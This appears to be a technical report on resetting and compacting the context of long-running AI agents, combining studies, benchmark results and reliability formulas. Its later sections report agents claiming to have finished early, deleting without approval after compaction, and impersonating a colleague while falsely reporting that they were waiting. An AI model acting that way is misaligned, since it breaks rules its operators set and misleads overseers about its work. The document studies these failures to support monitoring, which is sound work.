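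Models also differ in how much they gain from compaction. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% on BrowseComp, a test of web search, regardless of its compaction budget, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% in the same setup. The newer models are also better at searching, so their higher scores do not measure the quality of their summaries. But the flat score suggests that Sonnet 4.5 could not use the extra room compaction gave it.

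Operators should therefore retest their reset policy and other parts of the software around a model whenever they change models. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding tests.

### Keeping the full history outside the context

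Without resets, an agent still loses information at each compaction, and the log in Anthropic's hosted service limits this loss. The first version kept the log, the control program and the agent's working files in one container (an isolated environment on a server), so a container failure destroyed the session. Anthropic then separated them, and the control program now adds each event to a log stored elsewhere. If the program crashes, a new copy loads the log and continues from the last event.

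The log can also help after a compaction. Martin (2026) describes the design in the talk *Claude for long-horizon tasks*, and the accompanying write-up gives an example in which a summary records only that some tests ran, while the log still shows which test failed and what it returned. If the software puts that event back into the context, the compaction has shortened what the model reads without destroying any information.

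Storage alone did not help in tests by Salle and colleagues and by Saha, so a log is probably most useful when the control program searches it automatically or an operator uses it to investigate a failure.

A log also does not always show what happened outside the system. Suppose the control program crashes after sending a payment request but before recording the reply. The log shows the new copy of the program that the agent made the request, but not whether the payment went through. The new copy has to check with the payment service before trying again, or the customer may pay twice.

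### Restart loops and week-long projects

Other developers reset their agents with very little code. The best-known method is the Ralph Wiggum technique, which Geoffrey Huntley introduced in 2025. A one-line shell command restarts Claude Code every time it exits, and only the files carry over. Osmani writes in *Long-running Agents* that a developer can build a working long-running agent in an evening with a shell script and a data file.

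Reports about Ralph are hard to combine because the name covers two policies. Huntley's loop resets the context on every pass. Anthropic's official plugin blocks the agent's attempt to stop and keeps it working in the same session, with compaction. Success with the plugin is therefore not evidence that resets work.

Some users have also lost enthusiasm for the method. Wojcik published a ready-made version of the loop and worked on it for some time, but now rarely finds it useful (*I mostly stopped using Ralph*, 2026). On the site Code with Andrea, a developer recommends resets at chosen points instead. A person reviews a plan and its division into work items, and a separate agent then carries out each item in a new session. The developer believes that agents become less reliable once a session leaves a "smart zone". When an audience member proposed fixed thresholds for such a zone, Prabaker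 and Wilson did not endorse them and recommended testing each use.

OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* instead recommends lasting threads for projects that a user expects to revisit, so that preferences, old decisions and unfinished tasks accumulate in one place. OpenAI acknowledges that a long thread may cost more to run than a new one, but considers the continuity worth the expense for important work.

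The longest runs come from Cursor. Lin describes hundreds of agents that worked for close to a week on a web browser and wrote over a million lines of code. Another project, which replaced the framework underlying Cursor's own interface, took more than three weeks. In the system Lin describes, planning agents created tasks, other agents carried them out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. The next cycle started fresh. Lin concluded that agents still needed "periodic fresh starts to combat drift and tunnel vision".

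This supports resets only weakly, because the separate roles were introduced at the same time as the new starts. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a later version with no judge or fixed cycles, in which the agent in charge paused at random, stopped delegating work and claimed to have finished too early. Lin blames these problems on giving one agent too many roles, though they look like symptoms of a long run. The final design divided the roles again and ran for a week without intervention, relying on automatic summaries and a scratchpad that agents rewrote instead of extending.

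Lin also provides rare evidence about faults that a reset leaves in place. The agents were allowed to commit code with errors, but the error rate in the shared code stayed small and roughly constant. In another run, a major restructuring left the code badly broken, and the agents repaired most of it within days. Under the theory of incomplete resets, agents in later sessions were fixing damage from earlier ones. However, Lin gives no error counts, and fewer agents might take longer to repair a project.

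### Thirteen agents on an island

An MIT study, *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to testing what agents retain across many resets. It placed 13 agents, each alone on its own copy of a simulated island, for thirty hours. The agents ran on Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. The island had raised platforms, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Agents read text descriptions of it and could move, stop, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. They had no task, only instructions that encouraged curiosity. Whenever an agent stopped, the software prompted it to continue.

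Even with compaction, the agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops, so Cloos and colleagues reset every session each hour. Five minutes before the reset, each agent received a warning and an instruction to update its memory files. Writing these notes could therefore take up to a twelfth of the agent's time.

Cloos and colleagues say that the hourly resets helped, but they don't report how much agents idled with and without them. Some agents still rested between activities, answering each prompt to continue with a single punctuation mark. Having no task may also explain part of the idling. Even so, their report that resets helped complicates Anthropic's finding that resets were unnecessary. Anthropic's example was a run of about four hours, which could easily be too short to reveal a problem that takes several hours to develop.

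Each reset also returned the island to its original condition. Only the files in the agent's workspace survived, so faults could carry over only through them. One file recorded events and another held knowledge and techniques. At the start of each session, the software loaded the whole knowledge file but only a one-line summary of each event.

After the thirty hours, Cloos and colleagues gave the 13 agents four tasks, with an hour for each. They compared these agents with 13 others that used the same model but had blank memory files, so any consistent difference between the groups had to come from the files.

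| Task | With thirty hours of notes | With blank notes |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two, and the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two, and the best built 6 |
| Put objects on the Spire, the highest point | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire from the ground | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar overall, but two agents reached only four blocks | Similar overall, and every agent got above four blocks |

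With 13 agents in each group, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in the first row about 4% of the time. For the tallest tower, an hour may have been long enough for the agents to learn the skill without notes.

### What happened when a note disappeared

Cloos and colleagues then deleted selected knowledge from the files of three agents and ran each edited agent five times on every task. This is the most direct test of what happens when a handoff note leaves something out.

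| Knowledge deleted | Effect |
|---|---|
| Throwing the rock hard creates extra blocks (agent 2) | Five-block towers fell from six to two |
| A block thrown in mid-jump goes higher (agent 1) | Landing a block on the Spire took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds |
| Blocks must be thrown onto a tower because placing them is unreliable, which is false (agent 7) | Towers became taller |

The island starts with enough blocks for exactly two five-block towers, so agent 2 was limited to two once it no longer had the technique. Its scores on the other three tasks did not change. Agent 2 probably would not have rediscovered the technique quickly, since only two of the 13 agents with blank notes built more than two towers within the hour. The boundary loss from leaving out one fact therefore depends on the next task.

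Deleting a useful technique could improve results elsewhere. Without its throwing technique, agent 1 put more objects on the Spire, apparently because it went back to placing them by hand, which was slower but more reliable.

Agent 7 knew how to make extra blocks, but its false belief about placing them made it one of the weakest builders in its group. Clearing the context did not remove this belief, because every new session loaded it again from the file. An agent can sometimes correct such a note by testing it. Another agent had recorded that it could not place the rock, but it tried again from a greater height, succeeded, and used the rock to reach the Spire.

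Martin describes a similar case in the video game *Pokémon*. Claude saved a wrong note about its location and then fell through a trapdoor. It fell through the trapdoor again in all five further runs that used the same notes. An agent without notes made little progress, so deleting the notes was not a solution. A separate process, run between sessions, helped by comparing the notes with records of earlier play and correcting them. Martin calls this example anecdotal but says that other tests also showed improvements. The process needs the original records, which is another reason to keep a full log.

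The quality of notes also depends on the model. In Anthropic's *Pokémon* runs, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was still in the second town after 14,000 steps. It had written 31 files, including two with nearly the same facts about caterpillars. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had ten files and three gym badges. Its notes included failures, such as testing a wall along its whole length and finding it solid. The models also differ in skill at the game, so better notes explain only part of the gap.

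### A context rebuilt at every stage

The island agents lost their context on the hour, whatever they were doing. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead rebuilt an agent's context whenever its work entered a new stage. Its agents used engineering software to calculate quantities such as the stress in a loaded plate or the vibration frequency of a beam.

A planning agent first divides the job into steps, and the engineer approves the plan. For each step, an agent writes the commands, checks the result, and revises the commands if a check fails. The software discards the conversation whenever the work moves between writing, checking and revising, except during an exchange with the engineer or a recovery from a crash. The new context contains the current stage, the full plan for the current step, an inventory of the model built so far, and the locations of earlier records, which the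 agent can open when it needs them.

In the runs by Lei and colleagues, contexts began at about 11,000 tokens after each rebuild and never reached 55,000, even though the longest run took 1,144 calls to the model. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had found to stop early near its context limit, but they stayed far below the limit of a 200,000-token window.

The test covered six problems, each run three times. In 16 of the 18 runs, the answer was within 10% of the published value. With so few runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 99%. The test also did not include an agent that kept its whole history, so the success may be due more to the plan and the checks than to the rebuilt contexts.

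The runs suggest that a carefully designed boundary can be very safe. Agents revised their commands 134 times. Each revision normally involved two rebuilds, one before the revision and one before the next check, so there were about 270 rebuilds, not counting routine ones. Even if rebuilds had caused both failures, the boundary loss would have been less than 1% per rebuild.

However, these agents had help from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, which played the engineer. It reviewed the work at 134 points and corrected it at 27, always on a question of engineering, such as the direction of a load. By this report's definition, some of the errors it corrected might count as failures that outside help repaired.

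Lei and colleagues attribute both failed runs to checks that missed a fault. In one, the agent reported a stress with the wrong sign. In the other, two steps used inconsistent units. Each step was correct on its own, and the conflict appeared only when the agent extracted the results. By then almost the whole model depended on those units, and the attempted repair damaged it. The rebuilt context may have contributed to this failure, since it showed the agent only the current step's plan. An agent that could see the earlier steps might have noticed the mismatch, though it could also have overlooked it in a long history.

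MarkovSim prescribes exactly what the agent must record, whereas Martin found that agents did worse when developers prescribed the categories of memory too strictly. Both could be right, because every engineering job in MarkovSim passes through the same stages. Its designers could therefore predict what the next stage would need, which the builder of a general assistant usually can't do.

### What gets lost at a break

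Records of failed attempts are easy to lose, because an abandoned approach often leaves nothing on disk. Vaughan (2026) describes agents on Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench, which use an average of 9.9 million tokens per task, retrying failed approaches after compaction has removed their early plans and observations. The agent in the first section could likewise repeat Monday's library upgrade on Friday. MarkovSim avoids this by recording why each attempt failed. In one run, the agent needed four attempts to define parts of a curved shell, and before each retry it could read what had gone wrong in the previous attempt. Prabaker and Wilson recommend a similar log of the time, the attempted fix and whether it worked.

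Repeating a payment or an email does more harm than repeating a search or a test, which only wastes time. Before an action like a payment or an email, the agent should record what it intends to do, and afterward it should record the result. If a new session finds an intention without a result, it should check the outside system to see whether the action went through before trying again.

An interrupted action can also leave something half done, such as the undocumented, half-built features Anthropic described. In another example, from Lin, agents had to lock a shared file before changing it. Some forgot to release the lock, and others failed while holding it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three, mostly because they were waiting for locks. Lin does not connect these failures to resets, but resetting an agent that holds a lock could have the same effect. Locks that expire on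 their own would limit the damage.

In MarkovSim, the agent works on a temporary copy and replaces the real model only after every check has passed, so a break in the middle of a step loses at most that step's work. Resetting on a fixed schedule can give some of the same protection if, at the planned time, the operator lets the agent finish its current operation before resetting it. The five-minute warning on the island gave agents time to write notes but did not guarantee that they had finished what they were doing.

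Unfinished commitments are harder to detect because they may exist only in the conversation. When the agent in Anthropic's later sessions declared an application complete, it had lost track of the features still to build, much as Yue's agent apparently lost her instruction to wait. The feature checklist was meant to prevent this. An agent should also list its promises to other people as soon as it makes them. If it tells a customer on Tuesday that it will report back on Friday, a note written just before Thursday's reset may omit the promise.

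Finally, a new session may inherit a decision without the reason for it. The island study's design made this more likely. Agents were instructed to keep dates and the history of their beliefs out of the knowledge file, and the software loaded only one-line summaries of the events behind those beliefs. Agents were supposed to mark which beliefs they had verified, but a later session still had to open the event file to see the evidence. This may be part of why agent 7's false belief lasted.

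According to Lin, Cursor's agents passed on concerns, findings and departures from the plan along with a list of completed work. With that information, an agent in a new session can tell whether an odd choice was deliberate. For Monday's failed library upgrade, the note should include the error, so that an agent in a later session can check whether the problem still exists before trying again.

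## What the measurements imply for uptime

The mean-life formula can convert the losses measured at context boundaries into hours of work. The results are only illustrative, because they still use the invented hazard from the theory sections, a Weibull hazard with a scale of 100 hours.

### Mean life at measured boundary losses

The table applies the formula derived earlier, M(τ) = W(τ) / [1 − (1 − p) S(τ)], to four boundary losses. MarkovSim's engineering runs suggested a loss of less than 1% per rebuild. The 2% is the rough estimate for GPT-5.3-Codex in the experiment by Salle and colleagues. The 31.5% is the failure rate with the best summarizer in CompAct-Bench by Chen and colleagues, and it probably overestimates the loss in ordinary use. The 10% is a round number between 2% and 31.5%.

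| Boundary loss | Shape 1 (constant hazard) | Shape 1.2 | Shape 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reset | 100 h | 94 h | 89 h |
| 1% | No schedule helps | 138 h, reset every 8 h | 502 h, reset every 10 h |
| 2% | No schedule helps | 124 h, reset every 15 h | 357 h, reset every 14 h |
| 10% | No schedule helps | 100 h, reset every 69 h | 165 h, reset every 34 h |
| 31.5% | No schedule helps | 94 h, reset every 361 h | 103 h, reset every 70 h |

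Boundary loss affects the mean life most when the hazard rises steeply. With a shape of 2 and a 10% loss, the mean life is 165 hours. Cutting the loss to 1% triples the mean life, and raising it to 31.5% removes about four fifths of the gain over never resetting. By comparison, resetting twice or half as often as the best schedule shortens the mean life by less than a fifth. Doubling the scale doubles every duration in the table.

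The shape matters just as much when boundary loss is small. At a 1% loss, the best reset schedule gives a mean life of 502 hours with shape 2 but only 138 with shape 1.2, and with shape 1 (a constant hazard) every schedule shortens it. An operator who assumes shape 2 and a 10% loss would reset the agent every 34 hours. If the hazard is actually constant, those resets cut the mean life from 100 hours to 80.

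Estimates of the shape cover almost this whole range. In METR's newer data, which measure tasks in human minutes rather than run age, Zhao's median estimate across models corresponds to a shape of about 1.5. The shape is 1.3 for tasks that METR timed people doing and 1.0 for tasks whose human times METR only estimated, although fewer models had enough data for the 1.0 figure.

### Why no study supplies all the inputs

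An operator needs the hazard by run age, the boundary loss and the recovery time, all measured for the same agent doing the same kind of work. No published study reports all three. Mittal measured accuracy at each step, but on artificial tasks of at most 32 operations and without resets. Chen and colleagues measured what happens after one boundary, but not how the risk grew before it. Cloos and colleagues reset agents every hour for thirty hours, but did not vary the interval or measure a hazard.

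The measurements also use different units, such as human minutes, agent steps and fractions of a finished run. Combining one study's hazard with another's boundary loss would not describe any real agent.

Recovery time is the least studied of the three, because a benchmark run usually ends when the agent fails, so there is no repair to time. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents that corrected their own errors took a median of two steps to do so. Those agents were still working, whereas the recovery time R in the availability formula starts after the run has failed.

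R also includes the time before anyone notices the failure, and this delay can be most of R. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documented 22 failures that automated checks had missed in a personal-assistant system. They went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. Wu selected only silent failures, so these delays are longer than an operator should expect on average.

The next figures use shape 2, a 10% boundary loss and six-minute resets.

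| Recovery time | Availability, never reset | Availability, best schedule | Best interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 98.9% | 99.2% | 49 hours |
| 10 hours | 90% | 94% | 35 hours |
| 100 hours | 47% | 62% | 34 hours |

Once recovery takes much longer than a planned reset, recovery time has little effect on the best interval between resets, but it still largely determines availability. If failures go unnoticed for days, faster detection would raise uptime more than any reset schedule.

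### A randomized test of reset intervals

Operators could measure all three inputs on their own agents. Existing logs are a poor substitute, because people tend to reset an agent when it already seems to be performing badly. Failures after those resets would make resetting look harmful even if it helped.

Random assignment avoids this. The software picks each project's reset interval by chance before work begins, and the operator keeps to it. Assigning whole projects is safer than assigning single sessions, because damage from a long session could otherwise be attributed to the short one that follows. Such tests are feasible on live systems. *Wink* (2026) describes a 15-day experiment that split a coding agent's production traffic evenly and turned on automatic interventions for one half.

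For every session, the log should record the run age at each failure or planned reset, the time of each boundary, and when someone noticed and repaired each failure. It should also record why each run ended. In 26 of 58 hand-built runs in Wang and colleagues' study of failed multi-agent systems, a content filter stopped the main agent and the control software then issued a final answer that no agent had written, so a simple log would show those runs as finished.

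A session that reaches its planned reset shows only that the agent survived that long, so the analysis has to treat its failure time as unknown but later. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) handles such cases with a regression on individual steps:

ln[h(t) / (1 − h(t))] = α_t + Xβ.

Here the hazard h(t) is the chance that the event happens at step t if it hasn't happened already, α_t is a baseline for that step, and X lists the experimental conditions. An operator could measure t from the last reset and include in X the number of earlier resets and whether a boundary occurred within the last few steps. The baseline would then show how the hazard changes with run age, and the coefficients on earlier resets and recent boundaries would reveal incomplete resets and boundary loss, respectively.

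Failures just before a context boundary matter as much as those just after. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a task may fail after compaction even when compaction didn't cause the failure. Randomizing which projects reset isolates the effect of the reset. If half reset at hour 34 and the others continue, the two groups are alike until then, and any later difference comes from the reset.

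Resetting can increase failures over a short period but reduce them over a longer one. With a shape parameter of 2 and a 10% boundary loss, 11% of the agents that reset would fail within ten hours, compared with 7.5% of those that continued. Within 34 hours, 20% of the agents that reset would fail, compared with 29% of those that continued. Resetting leads to fewer total failures only after about 15 hours, so the operator should judge the policy over a full interval between resets.

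A shorter window is still useful for estimating the boundary loss, because *Slipstream* (2026) found that most deviations caused by compaction errors appeared within the first few steps. But a deviation is not yet a failure, and a wrong belief in a handoff note may take much longer to do damage.

In a sandbox, an operator can also copy the agent and its files at the boundary, reset one copy and let the other continue. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) used this kind of paired comparison to study refreshing an agent's observations, and separated the tasks that a refresh rescued from those it harmed. If a reset ruins 10% of runs and rescues another 10%, the average success rate won't change, although the boundary loss is 10%. Each copy needs several continuations, because even identical copies can end differently by chance.

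For a rough sample size, the operator can use Schoenfeld's formula from medical trials, as given in *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models*. With two equal groups, a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of failures needed is about

31.4 / (ln r)²,

where r is the ratio of the two failure rates. Suppose the operator compares resets every 34 hours with no resets, and the true mean lives are 165 and 89 hours. Then r is 0.54, and the test needs about 81 failures. Twenty agents working day and night would produce them in about 20 days. The formula assumes independent failures and a constant ratio between the rates. Neither holds exactly here, so the operator should plan for more.

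That test would include about 130 planned resets, enough to narrow a 10% boundary loss to a range of roughly 5% to 15%. If 1% of agents would fail in the same window anyway, detecting a 1% loss would take about 2,300 boundaries and as many comparison windows without one. With shape 1.2 and a 10% loss, the best schedule gains six hours, and detecting that gain would take nearly 9,000 failures, which is hardly worth the effort.

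### Hazard that depends on the agent's state

Run age may only be a proxy for what the agent is doing. An agent that has retried the same command five times is probably at greater risk of failure than one making steady progress, even if both started ten hours ago.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a program that estimates reliability from such states. It describes each step by features such as the type of tool and any error code, then groups similar steps into states such as planning, calling a tool or retrying. Next, it counts how often agents move from each state to every other state, to success or to failure. If Q is the table of probabilities for moving between working states, s the starting state and r the list of probabilities of succeeding directly from each state, the chance of success within d steps is

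s (I − Q^d)(I − Q)⁻¹ r,

where I is the identity matrix.

The program predicted this chance to within 5.3 percentage points on seven sets of runs that it had not used for fitting. But the researchers had generated those runs from the same kind of model that the program fits, so the test shows only that the program can recover such a model where one exists. The program also assumes that an agent in a given state faces the same risks at hour 1 and hour 50. An operator could check this assumption by fitting early and late steps separately.

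An invented example shows how a state-based model can change the case for resets. At each step, a clean agent has a 2% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated agent has a 5% chance of failing. If agents never correct themselves, 22% survive 100 steps. If a contaminated agent also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, 74% survive.

Self-correction makes scheduled resets much less useful. For an agent that has run for a long time and still has far to go, a reset to the clean state improves its chances if the boundary loss is below 40% without self-correction, but only if it is below 1% with self-correction. The limit falls because about 94% of the surviving self-correcting agents are already clean and gain nothing from a reset. If the operator could tell that a particular agent was contaminated, resetting it would be worthwhile up to a boundary loss of 16%.

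Contamination is difficult to recognize because an agent acting on a false belief may plan and call tools just as a sound one does. TraceToChain could therefore place both in the same state. The program partly guards against this by rejecting the fitted model if knowing the previous state, as well as the current one, helps to predict the next move.

### High availability and unacceptable behavior

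An agent can keep working while it breaks a rule. Shape 2 has six-minute resets, ten-hour recoveries and a 1% chance that each reset causes an outage. In this example, the agent also has one standing rule, to delete nothing without approval. In the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, agents broke that rule after a compaction in 30 of 100 sessions, compared with 13 of 100 when the researchers restated it. The example assumes that these rates apply to every reset, that agents break the rule only after resets, and that violations don't interrupt work.

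| Policy | Availability | Mean working time to an outage | Mean working time to an outage or violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset every 10 hours | 97% | 502 hours | 32 hours |
| Same, with the rule restated | 97% | 502 hours | 68 hours |
| Reset every 69 hours | 94% | 154 hours | 104 hours |
| Never reset | 90% | 89 hours | 89 hours |

The ten-hour schedule has the highest availability in the table and the shortest time to the first outage or violation. Restating the rule doubles that time without changing availability. An operator who chose the interval using only outage records would therefore pick the schedule under which the agent misbehaves soonest.

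Wang and colleagues' study of failed multi-agent runs distinguishes completing a task from completing it within the rules, which also requires every action to be authorized. In one run it describes, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where a code repository was. The agent renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A monitor that checked only whether the agent was running would have recorded no downtime.

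Output that looks normal can also hide a failure. In one of Wu's incidents, an error page ended up in stored data, and the model turned it into a news digest about a nonexistent crisis at the AI company Hugging Face. Every automated test passed. People reading the system's output discovered about 70% of Wu's silent failures, so an operator who wants to measure acceptable behavior needs someone to check samples of the agent's work, including its compliance with standing rules after each reset.
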